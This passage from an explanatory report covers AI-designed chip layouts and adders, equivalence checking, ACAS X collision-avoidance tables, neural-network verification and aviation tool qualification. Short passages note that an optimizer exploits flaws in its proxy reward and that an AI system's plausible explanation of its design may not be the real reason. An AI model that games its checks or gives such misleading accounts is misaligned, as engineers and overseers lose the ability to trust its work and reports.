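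The San Diego results do not suggest that AlphaChip's layouts are unsafe. After routing, all of the layouts in the new study met the factory's drawing rules except those for one design, where every method left some spacing violations because of a problem in the test setup. Many layouts, including human ones, missed their target speed, and an engineer would have to fix these layouts or run the chip more slowly.

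### What the unexplained positions could hide

Nobody can say in full why AlphaChip put each macro where it did. An engineer can see that connected macros are close together and calculate how much wire a different position would add, but the effect on timing is much harder to explain. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues ran annealing on Ariane five times, changing only the random seed for grouping the standard cells. The worst negative slack was between −95 and −104 picoseconds in four runs and −398 in the fifth. If an engineer moved one macro and the timing got worse, they would have trouble telling whether the old position had been important or the software had happened to produce a worse layout.

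A floorplan is unlikely to introduce a calculation error that goes undetected. The placement program outputs only coordinates, so it cannot add a gate or change a connection, and if later software did so by mistake, the sign-off checks would catch it. Placement can cause slow signals, interference between neighbouring wires and excessive current, but sign-off also checks for these.

The check on supply voltage is less complete because it depends on which parts of the chip the engineers assume are active at once. If two high-power macros sit side by side and no scenario has both heavily active, the analysis may miss a voltage drop that occurs in use. This resembles the missing load case in a topology-optimized frame.

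Sign-off usually doesn't cover some other properties of a layout, which are unconstrained unless somebody writes an acceptance criterion for them. A chip's power use and radio emissions can reveal secret keys to someone with a probe, and the placement of its parts affects the strength of those signals. Empty areas can give a dishonest manufacturer room to add circuitry, while a tightly packed layout may leave no room for a late repair.

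Ariane's 133 macros are all the same size, so they could be arranged in the same 133 places in about 10²²⁶ ways. Most of these arrangements would need far too much wire, but some would pass every check. AlphaChip's reward doesn't favor arrangements with security weaknesses, so any such weakness would be accidental, and engineers would find it only if they looked for it.

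## Arithmetic circuits found by search and checked by proof

Unlike Google's floorplanning program, which only chose where to place a chip's components, a program that designs arithmetic circuits could change what the chip computes. But arithmetic has an exact specification, so engineers can prove that a circuit gives the right answer for every input, even when they cannot explain its layout.

### Why different circuits compute the same sum

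An *adder* is a circuit that adds two binary numbers. People adding on paper work from right to left, carrying from one column to the next. A circuit that copies this method is small but slow, because a carry in a 64-bit adder may have to travel through all 64 columns.

Faster adders work out carries for whole groups of columns. Each group has two signals. The signal *g* is 1 if the group generates a carry by itself, and *p* is 1 if it would pass on a carry arriving from the right. For a single column with digits *a* and *b*,

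g = a AND b

p = a XOR b

where AND gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Group 2 and the group to its right, group 1, combine into a larger group with

g = g₂ OR (p₂ AND g₁)

p = p₂ AND p₁

The larger group generates a carry if its left part does, or if its right part does and the left part passes it on.

This rule is *associative*, which means that the order of combining neighbouring groups does not matter. With three groups, an engineer can combine 3 with 2 first or 2 with 1 first, and either way

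g = g₃ OR (p₃ AND g₂) OR (p₃ AND p₂ AND g₁)

A four-column adder, with columns numbered 0 to 3 from the right, needs the carry out of every column, so it needs the groups 0, 1∘0, 2∘1∘0 and 3∘2∘1∘0, where ∘ means combining. One layout builds each group from the one before, with three combining nodes in a row. Another builds 1∘0 and 3∘2 at the same time, then combines 1∘0 with column 2 and with 3∘2. It uses four nodes, but no signal passes through more than two. For 64 columns, the layouts range from 63 nodes in a row to a well-known one that is six nodes deep but uses 192, and there are far too many in between to try them all.

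### PrefixRL

NVIDIA's *PrefixRL* (2022) describes a reinforcement learning agent that searches these layouts. It starts from a legal layout and adds or removes one node at a time. According to NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a program then repairs the layout so that it still produces every group the adder needs, and turns it into gates. A *physical synthesis* tool resizes and duplicates gates to speed the circuit up, then reports its area and delay. The agent's reward is the improvement in both. NVIDIA trained several agents, each with a different balance between area and delay, to get a range of adders from small to fast.

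The number of nodes and the depth of the layout would have been much faster to compute, but synthesis changes the circuit too much for them to predict its final area and delay. Unlike AlphaChip's designers, NVIDIA therefore did not rely on a proxy for these measurements. Synthesizing one 64-bit adder took about 35 seconds, and training for that size took over 32,000 GPU-hours, with 256 CPUs supporting each GPU. The agent did not optimize power separately, because NVIDIA had found that power closely follows area in these circuits.

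The best adders in *PrefixRL* used up to 16.0 per cent less area than existing designs at 32 bits, and up to 30.2 per cent less at 64 bits, for the same delay. NVIDIA reported a 25 per cent reduction in area compared with an adder from a leading commercial design tool. It also said that its Hopper GPUs contained nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits, a count that includes copies of the same design.

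NVIDIA describes the best layouts as irregular. Bill Dally, its chief scientist, was still calling them "bizarre" in March 2026, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Every node follows the same two formulas, so an engineer can say exactly what each one does, but it is much harder to explain why the agent put a node where it did. The agent learned from one library of gates and one synthesis tool, so a full explanation would have to include the quirks of both.

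Even so, the associative rule guarantees that every legal layout adds correctly, so engineers call such a design *correct by construction*. But that guarantee depends on the repair step, the gate generator and the synthesis tool having no bugs. The paper reports no separate check of the finished gates, a check that chip makers normally run at sign-off.

### How an equivalence check works

*Equivalence checking* is a kind of formal verification that compares a new circuit with a *reference*, a circuit or description that people already trust. A single column of an adder is enough to show the steps. It receives two digits, *a* and *b*, and a carry *c* from the right. A textbook reference for the carry out is

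r = (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

which is 1 when at least two of the inputs are 1. Suppose a search program proposes

s = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

The engineer feeds the same three inputs to both circuits and connects their outputs to an XOR gate, so that *d* = *r* XOR *s*. The output *d* is 1 only if the circuits disagree. The engineer then uses a *satisfiability solver*, a program that looks for inputs that make a logical formula true, to search for inputs that make *d* equal 1.

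The solver works through cases. If *a* and *b* are both 1, then *r* and *s* are both 1, whatever *c* is. If *a* and *b* are both 0, then *r* and *s* are both 0. If *a* and *b* differ, *r* and *s* both equal *c*. Every case contradicts d = 1, so no such input exists, and the circuits are equivalent.

If the proposal had been s = c AND (a OR b), the solver would have found the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, for which the reference outputs 1 and the proposal outputs 0. An engineer can confirm the mistake by running both circuits on those values.

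A table would have worked just as well for only eight inputs, but each of the solver's cases settled several inputs at once. In a large circuit, one contradiction can rule out trillions of inputs. Solvers also record which combination of values caused a contradiction so that they never try it again. They can write out their reasoning for a small, separate program to check, so engineers don't have to trust the solver.

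Solvers can still fail to finish. Two adders are fairly easy to compare because the carry into each column has to be the same in both, so a tool can prove them equal one column at a time. Two multipliers built in different ways may have few matching signals inside, and the solver may run for days without determining whether they are equal. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to speed up solvers with machine learning. This doesn't have to weaken the proofs if the learned part only suggests which case to try next.

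### Why testing cannot replace the proof

A 64-bit multiplier, like a 64-bit adder, has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs. A machine testing a billion billion pairs every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

Testing a sample of inputs is likely to find faults that affect many inputs but very unlikely to find rare ones. If a 64-bit multiplier fails only when its first number has one particular value, the fault affects one input pair in 2⁶⁴, and a trillion random tests would have about a 1 in 18 million chance of finding it. Engineers improve the odds by testing values that often cause trouble, such as all ones. They choose these values from experience with conventional circuits, though, and a circuit found by search may fail on different ones.

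The proof also protects against a dishonest designer, who could build an adder that gives a wrong sum for one secret pair of numbers. No realistic amount of testing would expose the error, but an equivalence check would if it ran to completion.

### AlphaEvolve's rewrite

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic evaluation to decide which to keep. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes its use on an arithmetic circuit in the matrix multiplication unit of Google's TPU. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from the circuit, which engineers had already highly optimized. Google integrated the rewrite into an upcoming TPU.

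The change had to pass what the paper calls "robust verification methods", which it does not name, and TPU designers validated it. The change was also understandable, since it is usually easy to explain why a bit is unnecessary. For example, two numbers no larger than 15 add up to at most 30, so the sum needs only five bits and a sixth would always be 0. The change saved less than it might seem, because synthesis tools later in the process independently caught the same improvement.

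In another project, AlphaEvolve optimized compiler-generated GPU code. The team tested each proposal on random inputs during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. This order is sensible because quick tests discard most bad candidates, and only the final version needs a full argument for its correctness.

AlphaEvolve's later work on TPUs sounds less transparent. In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into next-generation TPUs.

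### What the proof leaves out

An equivalence check treats gates as perfect and instantaneous. It does not cover timing or power, which engineers check separately at sign-off. It also cannot show that a manufactured chip has no defects or will age well. A proof about the logic diagram would have been useless for Thompson's evolved tone detector, because the circuit depended on physical effects the diagram did not show.

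Leaks of secret data are a subtler gap. A chip's power use varies with the values on its wires, so designers of secure chips avoid putting a secret digit *s* on any wire. They combine it with a random digit *r* and store m = s XOR r. From time to time, the chip has to replace *r* with a fresh random digit *q*. Here are two ways to do it:

(m XOR q) XOR r

(m XOR r) XOR q

Both equal s XOR q for every input, so an equivalence check accepts either. But the second version first calculates m XOR r, which equals the secret *s*, and so puts the secret on a wire. XOR is associative, like the rule for combining carries. The freedom to regroup operations that lets a search program find a smaller adder would therefore also let it expose the secret, unless somebody had written an acceptance criterion to prevent this.

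The proof also inherits any errors in the reference. If the reference drops the carry out of the last column, a new adder passes only if it drops that carry too. This risk is small for adders, because addition is clearly defined, but larger for new kinds of circuit, where somebody has to write the reference from a description in ordinary language.

AI systems now write some of those references. In *BEHAVE*, published in September 2026, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues asked language models to write both a circuit and a reference model for checking it, then tested each against a hidden reference that people had reviewed. On 60 realistic tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra got 85 per cent of the circuits and 90 per cent of the reference models right at the first attempt. If a language model misreads a specification in the same way both times, its circuit will match its reference even though both are wrong.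 People make such mistakes too, and Wu and colleagues had to resolve inconsistencies in the specifications of older benchmarks.

Their own checks are not full proofs. The evaluator runs random tests, then uses a solver to find inputs that reach untested parts of the circuit. It can sometimes show that a failure is impossible, but only within fixed bounds. They chose this approach partly because correct designs may take different numbers of clock ticks, and comparing outputs tick by tick would reject some of them.

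### AI-assisted chip design in 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. OpenAI (2026) says it took nine months to go from initial design to *tape-out*, when the finished design goes to the factory. It says its models helped "accelerate parts of the design and optimization process", and also credits Broadcom's expertise in turning designs into silicon and close cooperation between the two companies' engineers.

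Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been more specific on the company's podcast. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* quotes him as saying that engineers took components that people had already optimized and "just pour[ed] compute into" them. He said this produced "massive area reductions" and improvements that would have taken human designers weeks to find. The blog post *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* quotes him as also saying that human designers could have come up with all of the improvements. Engineers who reviewed one said it was already on their list.

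If that is typical, the changes were probably more like the bits AlphaEvolve removed than NVIDIA's irregular adders, and anyone who asked could have learned the reasons for them. But this is an executive's account, and OpenAI's statement does not identify the components or explain how engineers checked their logic. In that statement, OpenAI reports that sample chips are running in the lab at their target speed and power, neither of which an equivalence check tests.

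The schedule is weaker evidence of what AI contributed. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, takes it as a sign that AI is accelerating chip design. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* attributes the schedule mainly to Broadcom's experience and guesses that the nine months began only after the logic was final. That guess contradicts OpenAI's wording, but neither source can separate the models' contribution from Broadcom's.

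Designing an entire chip this way is much further off. Dally said in March that verification is the longest stage of NVIDIA's process. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* reports that he would love to have AI design a new GPU on request, but thinks this is a long way off. In 2026, one AI system designed a complete, modest processor from a 219-word specification, but its developers checked the design only in simulation and did not manufacture it.

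Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), chip researchers from Meta, New York University and Stanford, consider what happens to design review if such work becomes routine. In *Academia x Industry*, published in September, they note that reviewers normally trace a design's rationale and compare it with layouts they know. This method fails when an AI system produces a correct design "that follows no recognizable pattern". Some students and designers already cannot explain why an AI-generated solution works.

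Losing this kind of review matters less for function than it may seem, because no reviewer could confirm 2¹²⁸ cases by recognizing a pattern, and a completed equivalence check is better evidence than an experienced engineer's approval. But a reviewer may also notice problems nobody asked about, such as a secret on an exposed wire. Lee and colleagues point out that much of what engineers know is unwritten, including why they told a timing tool to ignore a certain path. An AI system may violate the assumption behind such a decision without failing any check.

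These circuits are a reason to use mathematical checks as the reward when training AI design agents. NVIDIA's NVCell, which lays out small groups of transistors, already does something similar by rewarding its agent for each violation of the factory's design rules that it fixes. A sound checker is a much safer target than a proxy because it has no errors for a design to exploit. But an agent trained this way has no reason to preserve any property the checks don't cover.

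Lee and colleagues also want designers to provide explanations of unfamiliar AI-generated designs. These explanations would need checking too, especially if an AI system wrote them, because a plausible reason for a gate's position may not be the real one. Engineers can often test explanations of circuits. If a node in an adder is supposed to shorten the slowest path, they can remove it, repair the layout, and run synthesis again to see whether the adder gets slower.

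## ACAS X: aircraft collision-avoidance logic computed by optimization

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began researching in 2009, advises pilots who may be about to hit another aircraft. It looks up its advice in a table with millions of entries, which a computer calculated from a problem that people specified. Engineers can prove that an adder circuit is correct because every input has one right output. Correct advice to a pilot is harder to specify because the result depends on what both pilots do next.

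### Climb or descend

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and a collision-avoidance system is the backup for roughly the last minute before a possible collision. It first warns pilots of nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues an advisory that takes priority over the controller's instructions, such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not climb". Large airliners carry an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The airliner version of ACAS X issues the same kinds of advisory but chooses them differently.

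*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS chooses an advisory. TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines. If they will soon pass too close, it calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest advisory that provides enough separation.

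Engineers wrote these rules and could explain each of them, but they added many others to allow for sensor errors and differences in how pilots respond, and the combined effect was hard to predict. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that one update with only a few changes took nearly six years to develop and validate. More than 80 per cent of recorded TCAS alerts occurred during normal operations.

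The rules also failed when people did not behave as expected. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew descended, as a controller had instructed, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing the other crew's advisory, but its rules did not allow a reversal in that situation.

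### Computing the table

The airliner version of ACAS X describes an encounter by five quantities: the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally, and the previous advisory. Its developers modeled how these change, with the other aircraft accelerating up or down at random and the pilot's response time also varying at random. They then assigned a very large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

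A method called *dynamic programming* finds the cheapest advisory for every state by working backwards from the moment the aircraft pass. Let *J*ₖ(*s*) be the lowest expected cost from state *s* with *k* time steps to go. Then

Qₖ(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Jₖ₋₁(s′)

Jₖ(s) = the smallest Qₖ(s, a) over all advisories a

Here *c* is the immediate cost of advisory *a*, and *P* is the probability that state *s* leads to state *s*′. The table stores the *Q* values.

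A toy version shows the steps. Heights come in levels, and the aircraft collide if they are at the same level when they pass, which carries a penalty of 1,000. Without advice, our aircraft stays at its level with probability 0.5 and drifts up or down one level with probability 0.25 each. If told to climb, it rises one level with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2, because the pilot may be slow. Advice to descend works the same way in the other direction, and each step of advice carries a penalty of 5.

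When the two aircraft are at the same level and one step from passing, the average penalty for staying silent is 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. The average penalty for advising a climb is 5 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 205, so the lowest average penalty is 205. One level above the other aircraft, the average penalty is 250 for silence and 5 for a climb. Two levels above, there is no penalty for silence.

Two steps before passing, at the same level, silence costs 0.5 × 205 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 = 105, and a climb costs 5 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 205 = 50. Two more rounds give these results:

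| Steps before passing | Same level, silent | Same level, climb | One level above, silent | One level above, climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 205 | 250 | 5 |
| 2 | 105 | 50 | 53.8 | 6 |
| 3 | 28 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

Four steps before two aircraft pass each other, the best choice for a pilot one level above the other aircraft is to climb, but for a pilot at exactly the same level it is to wait. Waiting is best even though the second pilot is in more danger, because that pilot's aircraft may well drift up or down without any advice, and there is still time to act if it doesn't.

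The real table has the same delay, which Kochenderfer and colleagues say surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The delay avoids unnecessary alerts and avoids committing a pilot to a direction that the system would later have to reverse.

The full calculation may need as many as 10 million states, and in 2012 it took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. The possible flight paths outnumber the particles in the universe, but the recursion does not list them because each *J* value summarizes everything that could happen afterwards.

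In flight, ACAS X estimates the state once a second. Its sensors are imperfect, so it keeps a set of possible states with a weight for each, uses the weights to average the stored costs of each advisory, and selects the advisory with the lowest average. It also adds costs for things the table leaves out, such as the danger of descending near the ground.

### What people can and cannot explain

The developers can state the model, the costs and the recursion, and another engineer could use them to recompute any entry in the table. Dynamic programming also finds the best possible table for its model and grid, whereas topology optimization may stop at one of many good layouts. So when the table recommends a climb in some state, the correct explanation is always that every other advisory has a higher expected cost.

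That answer is of limited use to an analyst trying to predict what the system will do in a state nobody has examined. The expected cost combines a huge number of possible futures, and usually no short reason explains it. People can sometimes find one afterwards, as they did for the delayed alerts, but nobody could do this for millions of entries.

The costs are less well justified than the recursion, because no theory determines how many unnecessary alerts are as bad as one near collision. The developers adjusted the costs until they liked the resulting behaviour. Much of the engineering judgement that once went into TCAS's rules therefore went into choosing the costs.

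### Nine rounds of tuning

The main safety measure was the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near mid-air collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Because these are so rare, the developers generated millions of encounters from an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft move near each other, based on nine months of US radar data. To measure unnecessary alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an advisory.

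Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning over 15 months. Every version was substantially safer than TCAS, including the first, which was clearly unfit for use because it reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite.

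The first version also issued instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude 54 per cent more often than TCAS did. Pilots dislike climbing towards an aircraft above them, even when it is the safest choice. The first three versions alerted less than TCAS overall but issued more instructions to climb or descend, which disrupt a flight more than an instruction to level off. The team responded by adding a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds.

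Analysts found many of these problems by examining hundreds of individual encounters. A safety score alone would not have revealed them. A confusing sequence of commands is dangerous mainly if it makes pilots stop trusting the system, and the simulated pilots always responded in the standard way.

The last version had these results in simulation:

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% |
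| Near collisions caused by the system's own advice, as part of that ratio | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Disruptive alerts | baseline | 28% fewer |
| Altitude crossings | baseline | 53% fewer |
| Advisories later strengthened | baseline | 6% more |

Holland and colleagues give the reduction in all alerts as 59 per cent in their summary but 50 per cent in the text, and do not explain the difference.

The absolute risk ratios depend heavily on what the simulation assumes. The laboratory's 2012 comparison gave TCAS a risk ratio of about 9 per cent. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which TCAS cut the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carried it and 62 if both did and their pilots followed its instructions. Those factors correspond to risk ratios of about 12.5 and 1.6 per cent. Comparisons between the two systems are more reliable, because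 both faced identical encounters. Even these probably favour ACAS X somewhat, because its developers tuned it on the same kinds of encounters they used to measure it.

The 2012 version of ACAS X issued 38 per cent more advisories than TCAS during landings on closely spaced parallel runways, where aircraft fly near each other on purpose. This happened because the model did not explicitly include these landings, although they are common. The team later made a separate table for them.

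### From simulation to a standard

The developers also tested prototypes against a program that searched for failures. An optimizer's tendency to exploit weaknesses is a hazard in design but very useful in this kind of testing. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method, which uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequences of events that end in a near collision.

According to Sydney Katz and colleagues, crews flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight-test campaigns. These could not measure collision risk because the crews always kept a safe distance. They were mainly useful for checking the simulations against real flights, hearing pilots' opinions, and finding performance problems. A later nine-month evaluation of the system in ordinary operations across the United States showed that the traffic warnings and the software tracking other aircraft needed adjustment.

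RTCA, a US aviation standards organization, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. The current standard, DO-385A, gives manufacturers the logic as computer code, and an FAA order, TSO-C219, covers the equipment. Both systems broadcast a record of each advisory, so analysts can keep looking for problems in service.

Each version of ACAS X is accepted only for its own operating envelope. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS performed as intended. Sydney Katz and colleagues cite the accident as a reason to finish ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters.

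### Comparing the table with a proved safe region

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the system's developers to check a development version called run 13, whose two sub-tables had 698,819 and 38,053,125 points. They could not prove that ACAS X always prevents a near collision, because no advisory can help two aircraft that are already too close. Instead, they looked for the positions from which a pilot who followed a given advisory would be safe.

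Jeannin and colleagues assume that a pilot obeying a climb advisory accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity or more, which is at least about 8 feet per second squared. If an aircraft in level flight is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and its pilot responds immediately with that minimum acceleration, it reaches the required speed after 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 feet. From then on, its total climb after *t* seconds is 25*t* − 39 feet, so it needs 5.6 seconds to get 100 feet above an aircraft at its original height. It must do this before the two are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. If they are closing at 800 feet per second, the advisory is safe only if they start at least 500 + 5.6 × 800 feet apart, or about 5,000 feet.

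The full model allows for other starting speeds and for a pilot who takes five seconds to respond and may accelerate the wrong way in the meantime. For this model, Jeannin and colleagues wrote formulas for each advisory's safe region. They used KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to prove that no near collision can occur if ACAS X issues each advisory only within its safe region.

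Finally, they compared the safe regions with the advisories in the table. They identified parts of the table that were provably safe, and other states in which following the table's advice could lead to a near collision. They reported those states to the developers.

The 2015 analysis rejected any advisory that would become unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, even if ACAS X would have strengthened or reversed it in time, so a flagged state was not necessarily a real danger. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the proof to allow for later corrections, but still found conflicts with the real table, including unexpected behaviour after preventive advisories such as "do not descend".

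Simulation can easily miss such states because it generates encounters in roughly the proportions found in real traffic. An unsafe entry that aircraft almost never reach has little effect on the risk ratio, so the table could be much safer than TCAS on average and still contain unsafe entries. The comparison with the safe regions weights rare and common states equally, so it can find these entries but does not show how often they would matter.

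Such proofs have become easier to maintain. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which describes a way to generate safe-region formulas automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the ACAS X proof to show how a safety result can carry over when engineers rewrite the formula for a safe region.

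### The proof's assumptions about pilots

The safe regions assume that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, that the pilot follows the advisory, and that the sensors are perfect. The comparison also ignores the extra costs that ACAS X adds in flight. These are reasonable starting points, since most aircraft fly straight most of the time. But in the Überlingen collision, one crew did the opposite of what its advisory required, so a theorem that assumes compliance does not apply. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes one assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can act independently.

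The optimization depends on its model of pilots in the same way. Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified table computed on the assumption that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. It gives no advice in the last five seconds, because the advice would be useless. If the model allows pilots to respond at once, the table alerts later into the encounter. The real model covers a wide range of delays, but showing that it is wrong would still take recordings of real pilots, because neither the optimizer nor a proof that uses the same model can do so.

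### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, a version for large drones, can also issue turn instructions. Its table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a concern for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table using less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and both speeds. The network has 300 internal nodes in six layers and about 13,000 adjustable numbers. Its five outputs are scores for continuing as before and for turning weakly or strongly left or right.

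A network's inputs vary continuously, so checking it at a grid of points leaves gaps. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) say in *Reluplex* that the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification methods cannot prove that a network has no faults. Split among 45 networks, that is about 33,000 encounters each, only enough for a grid with eight values of each of the five inputs (8⁵ = 32,768). Each encounter passes through many states, but they lie close together along one path.

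Reluplex searches for an input that violates a stated property, much as an equivalence checker searches for an input on which two circuits give different outputs. Each internal node of the network computes a weighted sum *x* of the values reaching it and outputs max(0, *x*), so it is either *active*, passing *x* on, or *inactive*, outputting 0. If the state of every node is known, the network is a set of linear equations, which standard methods can solve. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, too many to check one by one.

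Reluplex at first lets nodes break the max rule, then repairs the violations one at a time. It tries the active and inactive cases separately only for nodes it has to repair repeatedly. After splitting about 10 per cent of the nodes this way, it could often rule out the remaining possibilities.

Guy Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on many networks and some on one:

- They proved six properties on every network they tried. For example, if the other aircraft is directly ahead, in the range of positions they specified, the network never advises the drone to continue as before.
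- They proved another, about distant and much slower aircraft, on 41 networks and ran out of time on four.
- One property failed on 35 networks, but they later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away.
- They could not settle one property in the time allowed.
- The last was false. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory to turn weakly left, the network should have continued that turn or ended the alert. Reluplex found an input for which it did neither, contrary to the table.

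Simulations had already exposed the last fault, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining the network, so Reluplex confirmed a known problem. Reluplex's clearest advantage over simulation was in the properties it proved. Those proofs relied on rounded arithmetic. Guy Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors but acknowledged that this did not fully guarantee the results.

They also tested how far the inputs could change without changing the advice. Around one of five test points, changing each input by up to 0.025 in the units they used never changed the advice, but a change of 0.05 could. Around another, changes of up to 0.1 had no effect. An average over many encounters would hide this difference.

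These networks became a standard test for verification programs. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, searches more efficiently. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) presents a method that calculates every output a network can produce from a given range of inputs, and was faster than both programs on two of the properties. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes another exact method, which again found networks that violated some of the ten properties. According to Sydney Katz and colleagues, verification has since spread to other safety-critical systems. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

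Passing all ten properties would not show that a network prevents collisions, because most of them describe sensible advice in a particular region, and the network could still give bad advice between those regions. A network that imitates a safe table can also introduce new errors. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) reproduces a comparison in which the network has unsafe regions that the original table lacks. Guy Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the safe regions that Jeannin's group had proved, to verify that following a network's advice avoids collisions.

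The networks in these studies are early prototypes. The accepted standard for airliners uses the table, and Sydney Katz and colleagues expect certifying neural networks to require new regulatory processes.

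## Qualifying design tools in aviation, from code generators to machine learning

Before an aircraft can fly with an optimized table like the one in ACAS X, the manufacturer has to show an aviation authority how it developed and checked the software that uses the table. Other programs help with much of that work, including code generators that write parts of the software and test tools that report whether it passes. Tool qualification sets out when engineers may rely on such a program without checking its output. It assumes that people can say what the tool should do and inspect how it does it, which is hard for an AI system that writes code.

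### How aviation grades software

The main guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, which RTCA publishes in the United States and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C. It grades software by the worst effect a failure could have. Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, in *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, summarize the levels:

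| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | How far engineers must trace requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft may be unable to fly on or land safely | To the executable program |
| B | Hazardous: serious injuries, perhaps deaths | To the source code |
| C | Major: safety margins shrink significantly, with possible injuries | To the source code |
| D | Minor: some inconvenience to passengers | Verification by tests is enough |

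There is also a level E, for software whose failure would not affect safety, and it carries no requirements.

Tracing gives airborne software part of a design rationale, because an engineer can name the requirement that each piece of level A code implements.

Engineers also measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. Suppose a program lets an engine's thrust reverser open only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled lever 1 or lever 2. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough:

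| On the ground | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Reverser opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | pulled | not pulled | yes |
| no | pulled | not pulled | no |
| yes | not pulled | not pulled | no |
| yes | not pulled | pulled | yes |

Engineers write these tests from the requirements, then look for code that the tests never reached. This is one of the few routine engineering checks for behaviour outside the requirements. If a program contains an extra branch that acts only on one date, for example, no requirement calls for a test of it, so the branch shows up as uncovered and somebody has to justify or remove it.

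### When a tool needs qualification

Under DO-178C, a team must qualify any tool that replaces, reduces or automates a required activity if the team does not verify the tool's output. According to AIA, the US aerospace industry's trade association, qualification provides assurance that the tool performs the activity as well as a person would. A separate document, DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe), explains how to qualify a tool.

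How much evidence the team needs depends on the software level and on the harm the tool could do. LDRA's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations*, a guide from a company that makes test tools, gives the three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a verification activity and could miss an error, and the team also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other verification or development activity.
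- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, but the team does not use its results to drop anything else.

Rapita Systems, another maker of test tools, publishes the full table of tool qualification levels (TQLs). TQL-1 is the strictest.

| | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and other work is dropped | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
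| Criterion 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

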